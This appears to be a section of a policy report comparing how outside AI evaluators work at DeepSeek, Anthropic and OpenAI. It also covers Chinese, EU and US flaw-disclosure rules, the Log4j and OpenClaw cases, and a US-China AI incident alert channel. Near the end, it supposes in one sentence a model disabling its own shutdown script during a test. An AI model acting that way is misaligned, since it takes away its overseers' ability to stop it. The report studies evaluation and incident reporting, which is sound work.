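In late 2026, American labs went further than DeepSeek in letting outside evaluators work inside the company. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. It compared the evaluators to bank examiners who work inside a bank. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares these arrangements, as the two companies announced them, with the Chinese ones.

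| Developer | Outside evaluators | Access | Developer's power over publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | Concordia AI | Inputs and outputs only | None |
| DeepSeek, V4.1 Flash | Fangcun AI | The same as any customer | None, since DeepSeek had no part in the work |
| Tencent, Hy4 | Alice and Fangcun AI | Testing before release | Not known |
| Anthropic | METR | Similar to an employee's | Can require narrow redactions but can't veto |
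| OpenAI | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire | Inside the company, within an agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

DeepSeek gave Concordia AI more freedom to publish but much less access than Anthropic or OpenAI gave their assessors. This is partly a trade-off, because an evaluator who sees only a model's answers learns few company secrets that would need redacting.

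But the difference in access limits which norms an evaluator can check. Concordia AI could find out how V4 Pro responds to a jailbreak, but not whether anyone at DeepSeek had run similar tests before August, or whether a manager had seen a bad result and launched anyway. METR's staff might be able to find that out at Anthropic. Since a framework is chiefly a promise about how a company will make decisions, outsiders can't verify it from the model alone.

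The American arrangements were also very new, so Chinese labs were not far behind an established practice. Anthropic's other evaluators still had less access and more limited rights to publish. A year earlier, outside testing in the United States consisted mostly of occasional tests by selected American groups, and China had almost none.

### Does DeepSeek fit the view that norms travel with people?

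DeepSeek seems to count against the idea that safety norms spread through researchers who train abroad. More than half of its authors with known affiliations have no recorded post abroad, and its founder studied in China. Yet DeepSeek paid for an assessment that included loss of control and gave up any power over the findings. Moonshot's founder has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, but its Kimi K3 did not clearly do better than DeepSeek's model in Concordia AI's comparison. With guardrails on, DeepSeek's model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

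That comparison is about how models behave, but the view's predictions are about how labs test them. It also matters that DeepSeek bought the skill from Concordia AI, which did the testing. Concordia's staff regularly meet people from American labs and had visited OpenAI only weeks before the assessment appeared. The laser builders in Collins's study needed contact with someone who had already built a laser, and a Chinese evaluator with foreign contacts could fill that role for DeepSeek.

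If so, DeepSeek may not have learned much. It had no role in designing or running the tests, which made the results more credible but gave its engineers little chance to learn how to do such testing. Some of them may also have foreign experience. Home-trained people make up most of the DeepSeek authors with known affiliations, but only about a third of the much smaller group who worked on all of its main papers. Either home-trained staff or colleagues who had been abroad could have decided to commission the tests.

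Regulation may also explain the assessment. Its title includes "systemic risk", the term the EU's AI Act uses for its top tier of general-purpose models. Its five areas nearly match the risks in the EU's code of practice, but leave out radiological and nuclear weapons. In 2026 the European AI Office also chose Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations to attend a workshop on what the office should require of outside evaluators. DeepSeek hasn't explained its reasons, but it may have wanted evidence for European regulators and customers, or for Chinese regulators, who had begun in September to warn about loss of control.

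DeepSeek's next flagship model should help distinguish between these explanations. If the company publishes tests by its own engineers before launch, and those tests find failures that aren't on any public list, its staff will have learned the practice even though many of them have never worked abroad. If it again buys an assessment that appears months after release, it will have accepted that someone should test for these dangers, but will still depend on Concordia AI for the skill to do so. If testing stops once regulators lose interest, the law will have been the main reason for it.

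## Reporting flaws across borders

A company decides for itself whether to test a model before release, but flaw reports often come from outsiders, who may live in another country and answer to another government. Since September 2021, Chinese law has required software makers to tell a ministry about a flaw within two days, often long before anyone has fixed it. An engineer in Hangzhou who privately warns a Chinese company is therefore in effect informing the state too. An engineer who warns a foreign project without telling the state may get their employer into trouble, as happened at Alibaba Cloud in 2021.

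### From private report to publication

Suppose a researcher finds that a popular program lets strangers read private files. She writes privately to the program's maker, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the fault. They confirm it, work out which versions it affects and write a patch, while she keeps quiet. If the fault lies in code the maker took from somebody else, the maker passes the report on to them. Once users can install the patch, she and the maker publish the details. If no patch is out by a set deadline, she may publish anyway, which gives the maker a reason to act on her report.

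Deadlines vary widely. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022) cites Google's 90 days, or seven when attackers are already using the flaw, and a final limit of 180 days for public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that connects researchers with companies. It traces the practice to the 1990s. Some companies that now pay for reports were once openly hostile to them. International standards bodies later wrote guidance on how makers should handle outside reports, and in 2020 the American cybersecurity agency ordered every federal agency to set up a disclosure programme by March 2022.

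Researchers and companies adopted the norm well before most governments did, even in Europe. In April 2022 only four of the EU's 27 members (the Netherlands, France, Belgium and Lithuania) had a national policy on coordinated disclosure, and nine had not begun work on one.

Scott and colleagues write that, for at least a decade, Chinese researchers dominated leading hacking contests and the bounty programmes through which companies pay for reports of flaws. In 2018, China stopped them from competing abroad. According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), the chief executive of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 had called software flaws "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China".

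### China's two-day rule

Three Chinese agencies issued rules on flaws in "network products" in July 2021, effective 1 September, as Duan and Xie (2021) explain in a law firm's note. A supplier that learns of a flaw must verify it, take immediate measures, and report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days. If the flaw is in another supplier's component, it must also tell the other supplier at once. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes the two-day deadline as still current.

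Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). They also may not release code that demonstrates an attack, or exaggerate how serious the flaw is. Much of this is compulsory coordinated disclosure, with the state also receiving the report.

English-language accounts disagree about who has to report. Schneier (2021) writes in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government. The regulation itself places the two-day reporting duty on suppliers. Article 6, as quoted in HackerOne's *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, only "encourages" other organisations and individuals to report flaws. But once a researcher tells the supplier, the supplier has two days to tell the ministry,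 so the ministry should learn of the flaw even if the researcher doesn't report it. Cary and Del Rosso think researchers may also have to report flaws they find in other companies' code, but their evidence is the Alibaba case, which has other explanations.

Accounts also differ on what researchers may share abroad. *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, from the American security company Recorded Future, describes a ban on disclosure to foreign entities. Schneier notes that researchers may still tell a product's manufacturer, even if it is foreign. By his account, a researcher in Hangzhou can warn an American company about a flaw in its own software but can't ask CERT/CC in Pittsburgh to coordinate the response.

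MIIT shares the reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response team. Cary and Del Rosso found that CNCERT/CC's partners can also see them, and that one partner is a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. The agency also runs a separate database, to which 151 security companies supply at least 1,955 flaws a year. Cary and Del Rosso think the agency almost certainly considers those flaws for use in attacks.

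Microsoft judged in 2022 that the new rules had probably contributed to a rise in the use of previously unknown flaws by hacking groups in China. It based that judgement on less than a year of data and didn't trace any particular attack to a flaw report. Still, researchers who disclose flaws to protect users have reason to worry about who else will read their reports.

### Europe and the United States

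Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers of hardware and software sold in the EU to report certain flaws, wherever the makers are based. The table compares this duty with the Chinese rules and American practice.

| | China | European Union | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must tell the government | Suppliers of network products | Makers of products with digital elements | Private companies have no general duty |
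| Which flaws | Any security flaw in their products | Flaws that attackers are already exploiting | Not applicable |
| Deadline | Two days | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | Not applicable |
| Who receives the report | MIIT | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | By custom, the maker |

The European deadline is shorter, but it applies to far fewer flaws. If a company took 60 days to patch a flaw that nobody was exploiting, the Chinese ministry would know about it for 58 of those days, while European officials normally wouldn't hear of it before the public did. The European rule still gives governments early knowledge of some unpatched flaws. Security experts objected to this while the law was being drafted, because spies or criminals might get hold of the reports.

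The American government faces a similar conflict of interest when its own agencies find a flaw. It uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for intelligence work. Recorded Future describes the process as generally favouring disclosure, but American officials still keep some flaws secret. The main difference from China is that a private researcher's report to an American company doesn't automatically reach the government.

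AI has greatly increased the number of flaws that these laws could affect. Anthropic, an American lab, has a disclosure policy under which it privately reports flaws to open-source projects. If a Chinese company supplies one of those projects, Anthropic's report would probably oblige the company to tell the Chinese ministry about the flaw within two days.

### The Log4j report

Log4j is a free software component that programs use to log their activity. The Apache Software Foundation, an American nonprofit, maintains it. In late 2021, Log4j turned out to have a severe flaw that, by one estimate, left a tenth of the world's digital systems vulnerable.

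Chen Zhaojun, a researcher on Alibaba Cloud's security team, reported the flaw to Apache in a private email on 24 November 2021. By 9 December he had written again to warn that people were discussing it on security forums. On 22 December news organisations reported that MIIT had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats. The ministry apparently objected that Alibaba hadn't told it about the flaw promptly.

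Scott and colleagues conclude that the ministry seems to have punished Alibaba for following best practice or something close to it. A US government review board similarly worried about "a chilling effect on future coordinated disclosure".

On a narrower reading, the ministry accepted the email to Apache and objected only to hearing so late. Alibaba's statement supports this reading, and the 2021 rules let Chinese researchers warn a foreign maker. Alibaba could have satisfied both the norm and the ministry by emailing Apache on 24 November and the ministry by 26 November. But Chinese officials would then have known about one of the decade's most serious flaws almost two weeks before it became widely known.

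The ministry may not have relied on the 2021 rules. An anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that the ministry had more likely used a clause in Alibaba's contract for the information-sharing partnership. If so, the suspension shows little about what would happen to a researcher whose employer had signed no such contract. Alibaba was also in wider trouble with the government, which had fined it $2.8 billion in an antitrust case that April, so another company might have received only a warning.

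The narrower reading seems the most plausible, since it fits both Alibaba's account and the text of the rules. But other researchers who saw the headlines could reasonably have decided that reporting a flaw abroad wasn't worth the risk.

### Log4j and the four views

We can't use Chen's email to test the view that norms travel with people unless we know where he trained and whom he had worked with. The wider history is a little more helpful. Chinese researchers had spent years taking part in foreign contests and bounty programmes, so many must have dealt with foreign companies whether or not they had studied abroad. That contact was probably less close than working side by side, but reporting a flaw takes little tacit knowledge.

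The case easily fits the view that open texts are enough, since Chen needed only a public guide and an email address. But the guide may not explain why he reported the flaw. He might have felt a professional duty to Apache, or he might simply have wanted a flaw fixed in software his own company used.

What other researchers did after the suspension is better evidence of whether law decides than the suspension itself, though the suspension appears to support that view strongly. Scott and colleagues compared reports to companies and open-source projects before and after the 2021 rules. They found that national rules affected how many flaws researchers reported in some circumstances, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than expected. A law that adds a recipient and still allows reports to foreign makers should have roughly this effect. However, their study came out only a year after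 the rules took effect, so it could have missed a slower decline.

American law also reduced reporting. According to Cary and Del Rosso's summary of the same study, reports from certain foreign companies fell significantly after the United States put those companies on its entity list, which restricts trade with them. So pressure from Washington as well as Beijing may stop a Chinese researcher from reporting flaws to foreign companies.

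The rules are a good example of localisation. Chinese officials kept the private report and the ban on early publication, and added a requirement to notify a ministry that already supervised the industry. The change also fitted an existing belief that software flaws are a national resource. Dark Reading's *China's Claim on Vulnerability Details Could Chill Researchers* (2021) describes a law that enforces coordinated disclosure but requires notice to the government. By that standard, Alibaba followed the foreign version of the norm less than three months after the Chinese version took effect.

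### Flaws in AI models

Coordinated disclosure assumes that somebody can fix the flaw, which is often only partly true of AI models. A software company can usually find and replace the faulty code. A developer whose chatbot gives dangerous answers can retrain the model or add a filter, but it can't be sure the fix will work when requests are worded differently. The same weakness may also affect models from several companies.

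Open weights make reporting flaws harder, because a fix doesn't change the copies that people have already downloaded. Whoever finds a flaw may need to warn the original developer, the websites that host the model and the companies that have built products on it. Publishing the flaw after 90 days puts pressure on the developer to fix it, but also exposes users whose copies may never be updated.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) makes three proposals. The first is a standard form for reporting AI flaws, with agreed rules for researchers who test models. The second is for developers to accept reports about a wide range of problems and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. The third is shared infrastructure for passing each report on to everyone affected.

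These proposals could work well in the United States, where reporting is largely voluntary, but the third might conflict with China's limits on sharing flaws abroad. A coordination centre in Boston, for example, would be a foreign organisation other than the manufacturer, so a Chinese researcher might not be allowed to send it an unpublished flaw. However, the 2021 rules may not apply to every AI flaw. A fault that exposes customers' data looks like an ordinary security flaw, but it is much less clear whether a model that answers dangerous questions has one. Researchers would need regulators to clarify this before they could use such a centre confidently.

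Formal systems for accepting flaw reports are so far mainly an American practice among AI developers, judging by those that Longpre and colleagues later surveyed. But developers elsewhere may still act on reports, as the French company Mistral did when it fixed the flaw described in *Whisper Leak*. Chinese law may also push local labs to open formal channels, since Article 5 of the 2021 rules requires suppliers of network products to have one and to keep records of the reports they receive for at least six months.

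An early case at DeepSeek suggests that a company may act on a report even when it has no obvious contact for receiving one. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet. They weren't sure whom to tell, so they wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile they could find or guess. DeepSeek secured the database within about half an hour. But this was an ordinary security fault, and closing a database is much easier than changing how a model behaves.

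### The OpenClaw flaw

Chinese researchers have also reported flaws in AI systems themselves. OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. On 5 February, MIIT warned through its flaw database that some versions carried relatively high security risks. CNCERT issued its own warning in mid-March, and the Ministry of State Security then published a guide called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". The title drew more than a million views on one social network.

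Concordia AI reports that researchers from the state think tank CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University then disclosed a flaw in OpenClaw and produced a patch for it. This is evidence of doing, in the sense used earlier. Supplying a patch also goes further than coordinated disclosure requires, since the software's maker is expected to fix the flaw.

The case can't show what a researcher does when the norm and the state conflict. CAICT belongs to MIIT, the ministry that receives flaw reports, so it had little reason to fear the kind of trouble Alibaba got into. It is also unclear whether the researchers told OpenClaw's developers or the ministry first, or where they had trained. A better test would be a case in which an engineer at a private Chinese lab finds a serious flaw in an American model.

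### A channel between governments

China and the United States have also agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. Unlike flaw reports, these warnings would pass between governments, probably after something had already gone wrong. Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two countries had gone two years without an official AI dialogue when Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start one. On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky (2026) in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*.

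Both governments announced the channel within a week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical, but the American one refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The two terms seem to refer to the same thing, unlike the single word *anquan*, which covered different concerns.

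The governments may still disagree about which incidents are serious enough to report. As late as 17 November, public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

China has a domestic scale that officials could adapt. In September 2025 TC260, the standards committee, published guidelines that sort AI incidents into harmful content, data security and cyberattacks, and grade each at one of four levels of severity. Companies are expected to notify regulators of significant incidents. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, notes that the guidelines don't mention loss of control. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could count as a cyberattack. A model that merely disabled its own shutdown script during a test would be harder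 to classify, though many safety researchers would want to know about it.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". These exchanges could eventually do more to spread safety norms than the alerts, because officials could pass what they learned to the labs they regulate. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

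The statements describe a channel for governments but no role for individual researchers. An engineer in Hangzhou who found a dangerous flaw in an American model would still have to write to the model's developer.
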